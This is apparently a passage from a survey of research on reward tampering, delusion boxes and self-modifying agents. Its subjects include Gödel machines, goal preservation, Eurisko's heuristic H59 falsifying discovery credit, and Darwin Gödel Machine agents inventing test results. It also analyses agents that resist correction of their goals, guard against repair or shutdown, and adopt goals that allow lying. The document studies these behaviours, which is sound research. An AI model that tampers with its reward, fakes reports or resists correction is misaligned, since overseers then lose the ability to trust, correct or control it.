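$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = C(u)$$

The agent can't expect any consistent action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter, who adapted this principle from Armstrong, illustrate it with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Rigging the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door.

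The value of a consistent action therefore reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

in which the received reward no longer appears. The agent values losing at −1/3 with or without the sensor trick. It can still learn, because the reward it actually receives changes its beliefs afterwards.

In a small simulation, an agent chose among 20 states, which combined five conditions of the world with four kinds of sensor: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. A reward-maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent formed its beliefs about ten candidate utility functions from two states where the designer guaranteed that the sensor was honest. Under most settings, only actions with honest sensors passed its test.

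The simulation confirms the algebra in a case built to satisfy its assumptions. Everitt and Hutter's theory covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and they leave longer sequences to later work. The condition also requires two sets of probabilities to be exactly equal, whereas a real machine would have only approximations. Everitt and Hutter do not know how much error would make the result fail.

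### State-based utility that endorses delusion

The restriction stops an agent from tampering with the evidence about its utility function. It is a separate question whether some utility functions favour tampering directly. Everitt and Hutter split the state $s$ into an inner state $\check{s}$, such as the position on a chessboard, and the condition of the agent's sensor, $d_s$. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, the value of an action is

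$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} B(\check{s} \mid a)\, u(\check{s}),$$

so the agent gains nothing by changing $d_s$ alone. This is a simple formal version of Hibbard's argument, though Hibbard told them that he considers his model-based functions different in spirit.

The theorem needs its assumption, as a counterexample shows. The agent's sensor is part of the world, so a utility function can depend on the state of the world and still refer to the sensor. Let $u'$ be some ordinary utility function and define

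$$u_{\text{RL}}(s) = d_s\big(u'(s)\big).$$

The utility function $u_{\text{RL}}$ is the number that the agent's sensor will report. In a lost game, $u'$ is −1, but $u_{\text{RL}}$ is 1, the maximum, if the sensor always reports 1. An agent that maximises $u_{\text{RL}}$ therefore prefers a rigged sensor, even though its model is perfectly accurate and it knows that it has lost and that the sensor is rigged.

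A value learner cannot use reward evidence to rule out functions of this kind, because they agree with every reward it receives, honest or not. Everitt and Hutter suggest that they may do little harm if the agent gives them little weight to begin with. Take the chess-playing agent from the section on the delusion box, which values honest play at 0.2, and let it give weight $w$ to $u_{\text{RL}}$ and the rest to the true utility function. If it takes the weighted average of the two, rigging the sensor and losing is worth $w - (1 - w) = 2w - 1$. This exceeds 0.2 only if $w$ is more than 0.6. The threshold depends on the values of the outcomes, and a smaller weight could be enough if honest play went badly.

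They also tentatively propose utility functions that refer to the sensor only slightly. Such a function would divide the state into short overlapping stretches, score each by the same rule and add the scores. The sensor occupies only a few stretches of a large world, so rigging it would change the total very little. They justify this by supposing that the designer cares about all parts of the world equally, so each place with a happy person adds the same amount. But an agent would maximise such a total by finding the highest-scoring stretch and repeating it everywhere. If the scoring rule is slightly wrong, the result could be very like a universe of molecular smiles.

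### Reading incentives from a diagram

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to look for such incentives before anyone builds an agent. A diagram shows the agent's decisions as squares, its utility as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its utility.

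When an agent scores its thermometer reading, its action affects the room, the room affects the reading, and the reading determines utility. The delusion box lets the action change the reading directly, so the agent can raise its utility without changing the room. If utility depends on the room itself, the reading can affect utility only by informing the agent's next decision. The agent therefore has a reason to want accurate readings, as Hibbard's agent did with the switches, but no reason to want high ones.

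An agent that learns from people can influence their feedback, which changes the utility function it learns and therefore its utility. The designer can prevent this in two ways. One is to make utility depend on what the person actually wants and treat feedback only as evidence of it. Pressuring the customer to say "tea" then doesn't increase utility, because she still wants coffee. The other is to have the agent use the feedback that the person *would* have given if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The robot would estimate what the customer would have said if nobody had pressured her.

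Both solutions depend on knowledge the agent may lack. The first requires a correct account of how people's words relate to their wishes, and an agent that trusted forced answers would still force people to give them. The second requires accurate predictions of what would have happened in situations that never arose. A diagram also shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is, and can mislead if the designer leaves out an arrow.

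An agent's actions can also change what people want. The agent could satisfy everybody by making them easier to satisfy, for example with drugs. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator, and proposes in his book that the agent should judge outcomes at one time by the values that people have at another. An agent planning to drug everyone next year would then have to judge the result by people's values today. This removes the motive as long as the agent can't affect the values it judges by. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and Hibbard wants AI systems to adapt as humanity does. If the agent regularly updates its standard to people's latest values, it may again have a reason to influence them.

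### Utility functions for AIXI

A version of AIXI with a utility function other than reward must also handle hypotheses that stop making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter explain that some of the programs AIXI considers may eventually stop producing output, and that no algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1.

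If $\nu(x)$ is the probability of a sequence $x$, and $\nu(xa)$ is the probability of that sequence followed by the symbol $a$, the missing amount is

$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_a \nu(xa).$$

Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. On this reading, the designer has to decide how much utility to give a history that ends. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation, and think it is equally natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

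Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.4 to a good future worth 1 and 0.3 to a poor one worth 0.2, and leaves the remaining 0.3 unassigned.

| What the missing 0.3 means (figures invented) | Its contribution | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with a utility of 0 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.46 |
| Death, with a utility of 0.9 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Ignorance | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.52 |

The last row uses a Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities do not add up to 1. Here it assigns the missing probability to the worst available future. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral gives AIXI's usual value when utility is a discounted sum of rewards, so their theory includes the original agent as a special case. The agent's values are also slightly easier to compute with the Choquet integral than with ordinary expected utility.

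The second row shows a danger in the first interpretation. If the designer gives an ended history a higher utility than most continuing ones, the agent has a reason to end its interaction with the world. Wyeth and Hutter cite work by Martin and colleagues, who found that an agent whose rewards are all negative becomes suicidal if death counts as zero.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function, which is roughly one where events in the very distant future can make only a very small difference to utility. Without continuity there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets utility $1 - 1/n$ if it first presses a button at step $n$, and 0 if it never does. Pressing at step 100 gives 0.99 and pressing at step 1,000 gives 0.999, so the agent can always do better by waiting longer, but it gets nothing if it waits for ever.

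## Agents that can rewrite themselves

The agents in the earlier sections could change the world, their observations or the evidence about their goal, but the program that chose their actions stayed the same. A real machine keeps its program in memory, and a capable enough machine may find a way to edit it. One action can then determine which program chooses every later action, and even which utility function that program maximises.

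An agent that can rewrite itself can replace its own utility function, which makes it less clear what a degenerate maximum is. If the agent judges a change by its present utility function, it has a reason to keep that function, however badly the designer chose it, and to get better at maximising it. If it instead judges a change by the function it will have afterwards, it does best to install one that gives every outcome the maximum score, which is utility tampering. Small details in the agent's equations determine which it does.

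### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with some ordinary way of choosing actions, which may be quite poor. Alongside this runs a proof searcher, which writes candidate replacements for the machine's software and tries to prove theorems about them. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software (including the proof searcher), whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. Typically, utility is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

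$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $t$ is the present and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher looks for a theorem of the form

$$u(\text{switch to the new program at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1).$$

If it finds a proof before time $t_1$, it hands control to the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

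If the machine doesn't switch now, its old program will keep searching and might find a better replacement later, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting. Suppose the machine earns 10 units of reward a day, has 100 days left, and would discover in ten days how to earn 25 a day. Waiting is worth 10 × 10 + 90 × 25 = 2,350 units. A rewrite that doubles the current reward but deletes the proof searcher is worth only 100 × 20 = 2,000, so the machine can't prove that it should make this change. A version that also doubles the reward but keeps the searcher running is worth 10 × 20 + 90 × 25 = 2,450, so the machine can adopt it. Schmidhuber calls this result the Global Optimality Theorem. It also covers later rewrites, because a change that led to harmful ones would have a lower expected utility from the start.

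Some of these proofs may be easy, since the machine only has to show which option is better, not calculate the utility of each. But Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will have to ignore some good rewrites. It will also miss any whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber is not worried, because he thinks people couldn't do much without a proof either. He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, since engineers regularly adopt changes that they have tested but can't prove are improvements, as does the Darwin Gödel Machine in the next section.

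*Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a more basic difficulty. Suppose the machine considers a successor that also acts only on proofs. The natural way to approve it is to argue that whatever the successor proves must be true. But by Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. Axioms that allowed the machine to prove this for every statement would be inconsistent, and a machine using them could prove that any rewrite was good, including a disastrous one. With weaker axioms, the machine may be unable to approve obvious improvements.

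### How proof preserves a bad objective

Schmidhuber lets the designer give the Gödel machine any utility function $u$ that can be stated formally. The machine may replace $u$ only if it can prove that the replacement is better *according to $u$*, so even with a perfect proof searcher it would never check whether $u$ was worth maximising. The rule therefore protects both good and bad objectives from careless rewrites.

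Schmidhuber also suggests using a Gödel machine to choose the actions of his curious agents. If such a machine sought compression progress and could correctly prove that Yudkowsky's encryption device would bring the most, it would rewrite itself to operate the device as efficiently as possible.

Schmidhuber gives a similar example, noting that in some environments "reward is maximized by becoming dumb". The machine may only need to repeat one action as quickly as it can to activate its pleasure centre, and it might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting, but a delusion box could make many interesting environments much like them.

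Requiring proof does not keep a machine from using a delusion box, as one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms shows. The axiom adds 3 to the machine's total reward whenever an input sets two particular memory cells to 1, and only external inputs can change those cells. The box's output arrives as an external input, so the machine can prove that programming the box to send two 1s forever will increase its reward. Ring and Orseau note in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the box.

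### Why an agent would protect its goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification, whether or not they rely on proof. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain the reasoning with a paperclip-making machine that considers switching to thumbtacks. The machine can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce. A future self with the thumbtack goal would make fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps its current goal.

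Omohundro also expects such systems to protect the part that measures utility from corruption. This seems to conflict with Ring and Orseau's conclusion that a reward-maximiser will use the delusion box. Miller and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two claims. If a machine manipulates the internal meter that was supposed to track its progress towards some goal, they think the designers were wrong about its goal. The machine's goal was a high number on the meter, and its earlier work was only a means to that. It would therefore protect the meter from anyone who tried to lower the number.

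On this view, goal preservation makes it urgent to get the objective right the first time. If a designer discovered that a cleaning robot was rewarded when its sensor detected no dust, rather than when the floor was clean, the designer would want to correct the mistake. But a capable robot would foresee that the correction would reduce its reward.

### Agents whose code lies in the world

Omohundro's argument is informal. Ring and Orseau examine a related question in a mathematical model where the environment can read and change the agent's code. An external computer of unlimited speed runs the code, so thinking takes no time, but the code itself is stored in the world. The agent's action now has three parts,

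$$a_t = \langle d_t,\, a^e_t,\, c'_t \rangle,$$

where $d_t$ is a program for the delusion box, $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action and $c'_t$ is the code that the agent proposes for its next step. The environment replies with an observation and with $c_t$, the code that will actually run next, which need not be the code the agent proposed. When the agent plans, it therefore has to consider what each possible future code would do.

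In an earlier companion paper, the environment could only read the agent's code, but even that allows it to promise the agent a reward of 1 at every step if the agent turns itself into a "simpleton", a program that takes the same action for ever. Suppose a reward-maximiser earns 0.6 per step and plans for the next 100 steps. Refusing is worth 60 and accepting is worth 100, so the agent accepts if it trusts the offer. If a false offer would leave it with nothing, it should accept whenever it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine.

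The agent does receive more reward, and it has not tampered with its reward or its utility function, but the designer now owns a machine that can do only one thing. A knowledge-seeker would usually refuse to become such a machine, because it could learn very little by repeating one action.

Ring and Orseau call agents mortal if a change to their code can leave them unable to maximise their utility function. To study what mortality does to an agent, they define a survival agent, which cares only about keeping its original code $c_0$:

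$$u_t = 1 \text{ if } c_t = c_0, \quad\text{and}\quad u_t = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Such an agent benefits from learning about dangers, but according to their Statement 5, it will stop exploring in some environments. For example, action 1 might leave the agent alone, while action 0 deletes its code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent is sufficiently convinced of this, it never tries action 0 again, because action 1 already gives it the maximum utility. If action 0 later became harmless, or useful for avoiding another danger, the agent would never find out.

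Statement 6 makes the more surprising claim that, under certain conditions, a reward-maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can only ever run one of two programs, the reward-maximiser's original code or a simpleton. The simpleton always takes the same ordinary action, never replaces itself and always sets the box's output to 0, so it receives no reward. They also assume that the box can replace the reward while leaving the agent a full view of the world, including its true reward. The argument concerns an ideal agent that already knows the true environment.

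The two agents plan equally far ahead, so it is enough to show that they get the same utility at each step. If the original code was in charge at the previous step, it set the box to output a reward of 1, because an agent that set a lower reward would not be maximising its reward. Otherwise the code was the simpleton, and the reward is 0.

| Program in charge at the previous step | Reward-maximiser's utility | Survival agent's utility |
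|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1 | 1 |
| Simpleton | 0 | 0 |

Any plan that is best for one agent is therefore best for the other. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that must still learn about its environment to behave similarly eventually.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends largely on what the simpleton does with the box. If the simpleton set the box to 1, the reward-maximiser would lose nothing by being replaced. In environments like the companion paper's, where becoming a simpleton could bring full reward for ever, a survival agent would keep its code but a reward-maximiser would give it up, because a reward-maximiser protects its code only when its reward depends on that code.

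That may often be true in practice. People who built a machine to do useful work will want to repair it when they find it feeding itself rewards, and the repair would end those rewards. The machine can also predict this, because it has changed only its reward and not its view of the world.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker usually has to replace what it sees to fake its goal, so it may first try to make itself safe, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker has a harder problem because it must watch the world to avoid danger, but everything it sees may cause a prediction error.

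The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, since a simpleton can't investigate anything. Under Statement 7, however, it does not reduce to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this for a closely related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. That agent can be surprised only if its original code is intact, but keeping the code intact doesn't guarantee surprises, so it still has to look for them.

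### Three ways to judge a change

Ring and Orseau's agents consider what their future code would do. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask what happens if a designer builds an agent that doesn't do this, or one that judges the future by the wrong utility function. They assume the agent can change itself in any way at any time. Each action has an ordinary part, such as a chess move, and a part that sets the agent's next policy or utility function.

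One example is a chess-playing agent that enters its moves as text. Its utility function is the reward it gets for winning. A bug in the program lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action.

Write $u_t$ for the agent's present utility function and $\pi$ for its present policy. An action may install a new function $u_{t+1}$ or a new policy $\pi_{t+1}$. Let $h'$ be the history after the next observation, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas:

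$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]$$

In each case, $V$ is the value of the later steps, calculated by the same rule. The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will keep following its present policy, however it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but foresees that modifying itself will change how it behaves.

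Suppose the agent plays one short game per step, gets 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and wins 60% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, getting 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so playing honestly forever is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the agent types the command, it still plays the present game well, but from the next game on it has no reason to prefer one move to another and wins only 5% of the time. Its wins are then worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 10) = 1.05.

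| Agent (all figures invented) | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of typing the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 | Keeps its utility function |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each row. For the hedonistic agent, always installing a utility function that returns 1 is optimal, because it gives $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any policy could achieve. After that, the agent's actions in the world don't affect its score. It might be indifferent to being switched off or, in the worst case, care only about surviving to keep receiving its false utility.

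The ignorant agent has no reason to make or avoid such a change, because it gives the same value to two actions that differ only in how they alter the agent. It might damage itself by accident, as a Mars rover might drive into a rock and break its own computer.

The theorem for the realistic agent is the reassuring one. If its initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, then every later policy $\pi_t$ that it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function:

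$$Q^{\text{realistic}}_1\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big) = Q^{\text{realistic}}_1\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

Suppose the agent is considering a new policy that would choose badly after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation at least a small probability, this policy has a lower expected value than the present one, so an optimal agent won't adopt it. The same argument applies at every later step. It covers only histories that the agent's actual choices can produce, so a new policy may still prescribe nonsensical actions in situations that never arise.

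Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of the ignorant agent, which could still choose a different optimal policy and break itself. Their theorem covers all of the realistic agent's optimal policies. The designer also doesn't need to penalise self-modification. A penalty would prevent harmless changes, such as making the program faster.

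The realistic agent's good performance is almost true by definition, because the same utility function, $u_1$, guides its choices and measures its performance. If $u_1$ is wrong, the agent will resist anyone who tries to correct $u_1$. It may also remove features the designer wanted, such as random exploration, if they lower its expected utility. If the designer planned to replace $u_1$ gradually as the agent learned about people's values, the agent would rather stop learning. Dewey's value learner does not have this problem, because learning changes its beliefs about which utility function is right but not the formula that weights the utility functions by those beliefs.

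The theorem also does not cover tampering with the agent's inputs. The realistic chess player would not replace its utility function, but it might still reprogram the chessboard to report wins, because its utility is the reward it receives. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for this kind of interference with evidence or reward, not for the hedonistic agent's change of utility function.

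### Changing a goal to win trust

The theorem for the realistic agent assumes that the environment's responses don't depend on how the agent has modified itself. An environment that rewards an agent for becoming a simpleton breaks this assumption, as do people who treat a machine differently after reading its code. In either case, a realistic agent might have good reason to change its utility function.

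Omohundro noted one such case in 2008: an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show this to its opponents to deter them from attacking. Miller and colleagues develop the idea and give three conditions for most cases. The agent must expect to do better by its *old* utility function after the change, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly.

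Their simplest example is a promise. Suppose a paperclip-making machine can make 100 paperclips if Alice helps it and 10 if she doesn't (the numbers are invented). It promises her a reward that would leave it with 80. But once she has helped, the machine would do better to break the promise and keep all 100. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the machine makes 10. If it visibly adopts a utility function that deducts 50 for a broken promise, breaking the promise scores 100 − 50 = 50 and keeping it scores 80. Alice can then trust the machine, and it ends up with 80 paperclips, which is also better than 10 under its old utility function.

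An agent would not always want to make itself honest. Suppose it defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and only raid the fields if they are unsure. If everyone knows that the agent can't lie, they will believe it when it says the castle is strong. But its silence then reveals a weak castle, so it loses the castle half the time. If it can lie, nobody believes what it says, and it always suffers a raid. If the agent loses 10 units of utility when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, it loses 5 on average if it can't lie and only 2 if it can.

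A machine could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers leave it alone. If its original goal was to maximise the number of paperclips, it could even exploit its enemies by acquiring a strong and visible dislike of green ones. Anyone who wanted to hurt it would then make green paperclips, which still count towards the original goal.

The drawback of changing goals in this way is that the new agent will sometimes act against the old goal. The machine would do better if it could convince Alice that it had changed when it hadn't, and then keep all 100 paperclips. Other agents will therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake. The machine might also hide a program that restores its old goal later. Its new self would have a reason to find this program and remove it.

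A series of voluntary changes can leave an agent with a goal opposed to its original one. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives half its weight to each product. They then meet a hostile agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their shared goal the thumbtacks gained through peace would outweigh the loss of all paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it judged each change to be an improvement at the time.

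It could have guarded against this by adding a strong aversion to any later change that conflicted with its original goal. But the thumbtack maximiser would then have had less reason to trust it, because an agent concedes little by adopting a new goal that still serves its old one.

Miller and colleagues treat these cases as exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. They challenge only a strong version of the thesis, which applies in every environment. A machine far more powerful than everything around it would not need anyone's trust, so it could keep its original goal. At the other extreme, they imagine many equally advanced machines competing for scarce resources, where even a slight disadvantage is fatal. If a machine gains resources by devoting more of its utility function to influencing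 others, the survivors will devote almost all of it to that. This conclusion holds only if the machines fail to agree on a limit, and machines that can read each other's goals may be unusually good at making such agreements. In all of these scenarios, a machine has little reason to adopt the goal its designer intended unless it needs the designer's trust.

### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent always chooses the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that make small mistakes, where the chosen action's value may be up to $\epsilon$ below the best available. Even with this limit, an agent may install a much worse version of itself.

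For example, suppose an agent gets 1 each time it presses one button and 0 each time it presses another. Its discount factor is 0.9, so the most it can get is 10, and it tolerates a loss of $\epsilon = 0.01$. It could replace itself with a program that presses the first button for 66 steps and the second forever after that. Judged from now, the agent loses only $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, or about 0.0096, because the later steps are so heavily discounted. But from step 67 on, the program is useless to anyone who still wants the first button pressed.

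In general, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ looks like a loss of only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. The agent's initial tolerance therefore allows an expected loss at step $t$, measured from that step onwards, of up to

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With the numbers above, the limit is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.10 at step 23, 1.03 at step 45, and the full 10 at step 67. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same $\epsilon$, the limit reaches its maximum of 100 at about step 918. An agent that could not modify itself would choose again at each step with the same tolerance, so its loss would never exceed $\epsilon$.

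The limit also applies only to the expected loss. The agent could install a program that behaves disastrously after an observation with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Even if the agent then lost all utility from the second step on, a loss of 9, the expected loss would be only 0.009.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to do so badly. An agent's mistakes might be random and not add up in the same direction. The analysis also assumes that nobody can step in to correct the agent. Still, it shows that the guarantee for a perfect agent does not hold for a nearly perfect one.

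Agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs do much better. If an agent's utility function is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$ per step, its loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.2 with the same numbers. If its probabilities for the next observation are never wrong by more than 0.01, its loss is at most about 1.65. Neither bound grows with time, because an agent that always does what it thinks best won't install a successor it thinks is worse.

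However, the result for utility functions offers little protection against degenerate maxima, because it requires the function to be nearly right for *every* possible history. A designer who overlooks a policy such as driving in circles can't guarantee this. Once the error reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit on the agent's loss is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is everything the agent could have achieved.

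## Systems that rewrote or graded themselves

The Gödel machine and the realistic agent both work out what a change to their code would do before making it. Programmers who build self-rewriting systems usually let the system try a change and keep it if the score goes up. The score may go up because the system has become better at its task or because the change has interfered with the scoring.

### Eurisko and the rule that took credit

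Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that he conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford. Eurisko searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and war games, and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding such ideas. One heuristic it produced recommends looking for a fast way to compute a function's inverse if anyone will need that inverse even once. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had stalled because it couldn't produce new heuristics for the fields it reached.

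Eurisko stored heuristics in the same format as numbers or spaceships, so one heuristic could examine or change another. One heuristic recommended generalising any heuristic that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied it to H12, making a copy that used "or" instead of "and" in the test for whether the heuristic might be relevant. The copy passed this test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than H12. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in such a test.

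Every concept in Eurisko had a Worth between 0 and 1,000 that changed with its record. In a space-battle game, the energy gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100, because simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to it. Heuristics had a Worth too, and Eurisko chose those with higher Worth, other things being equal.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what it was doing so well. After monitoring it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

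This was input tampering, because H59 had falsified the record of who discovered the conjectures. The conjectures were as valuable as before, and Eurisko still rewarded discoverers as Lenat intended. Lenat had not foreseen this kind of trick and found it particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code, which he called a "meta-level", where the rest of the system could not modify it. Such a barrier has to cover everything that feeds into the score. If Lenat had protected the calculation of Worth but not the list of discoverers, H59 could have kept falsifying the list.

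Other changes damaged the program itself. One new heuristic was that all machine-created heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily, this heuristic was one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem. When Lenat added descriptions of Lisp, the language he had written the program in, Eurisko identified the language's basic symbols and began overwriting parts of them, which destroyed the environment it was running in.

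### Winning by loopholes

Eurisko's best-known success came in a tournament where each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Most players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns, which the game's designers had calculated was the best kind of fleet. Eurisko simulated thousands of choices about armour, speed and weapons, and arrived at 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small missiles. It won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

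Some of the fleet's strength came from oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew's size to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. The fleet also had one tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would then start again.

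The organisers changed the rules to remove these loopholes. The new rules closed some but created others, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

The result suited Lenat, who wanted to win the tournament and not to learn about real naval warfare, but it was a failure for the game's designers, who wanted rules that rewarded sensible fleets. The case is closest to a made-to-order stimulus, because the program tampered with nothing and designed a fleet that scored well under the rules as written.

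Lenat's account is not evidence of what such a program does when left alone, because he intervened throughout. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked. He credited the victory about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Lenat had never released the source code, and its author knew of nobody who had confirmed the results.

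### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. They argue that proof is impossible in practice for most changes to a modern AI system. For example, an extra tool for running tests might cause the language model using it to make mistakes, even if the tool seems an obvious improvement.

Their system begins with one coding agent, a short Python program that passes a programming task to a language model and lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model itself never changes. The agent can rewrite only the program around it, including its tools and the order in which it does things. Each round has four steps:

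1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working descendants, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's test results and suggests one new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

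The archive can keep changes that are not improvements, and two agents in the ancestry of the best one scored lower than their parents. Accepting such changes would be reckless in a Gödel machine, which may overwrite its old program for good, but the archive also keeps the old versions, so a bad change wastes little more than the time spent testing it.

The main tests were SWE-bench, which requires fixes to real Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Each run produced 80 new agents, and the SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

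| Test | Tasks solved by first agent | Tasks solved by best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the best agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the best agent from the Polyglot run | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0% | 59.5% |

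Agents gained 24 points on the Polyglot tasks used to choose between them, but only 16.5 on the full set. Some shrinkage is normal, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Most of the improvement was still real, since agents also did better on a benchmark that wasn't used to select them. The improvement came from sensible changes. The first agent could only view and replace whole files, while later ones could edit a few lines, try a task several times and choose the best attempt.

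### A perfect score for removing the evidence

When the record of its earlier work was very long, the language model in these agents sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed in a thousandth of a second, although it had run none of them. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which developed the system with a university laboratory, describes this as hacking the reward function. It looks more like an ordinary error, because the benchmarks scored the finished code. An invented log did not raise the agent's score, and it misled the agent about whether its changes worked.

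Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to fix the problem and used a new score to measure its success. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its program wrote special markers into the log. A model that invented a tool result tended to imitate the log, including the markers, so a checking program could detect the fake by finding markers in text the model had written.

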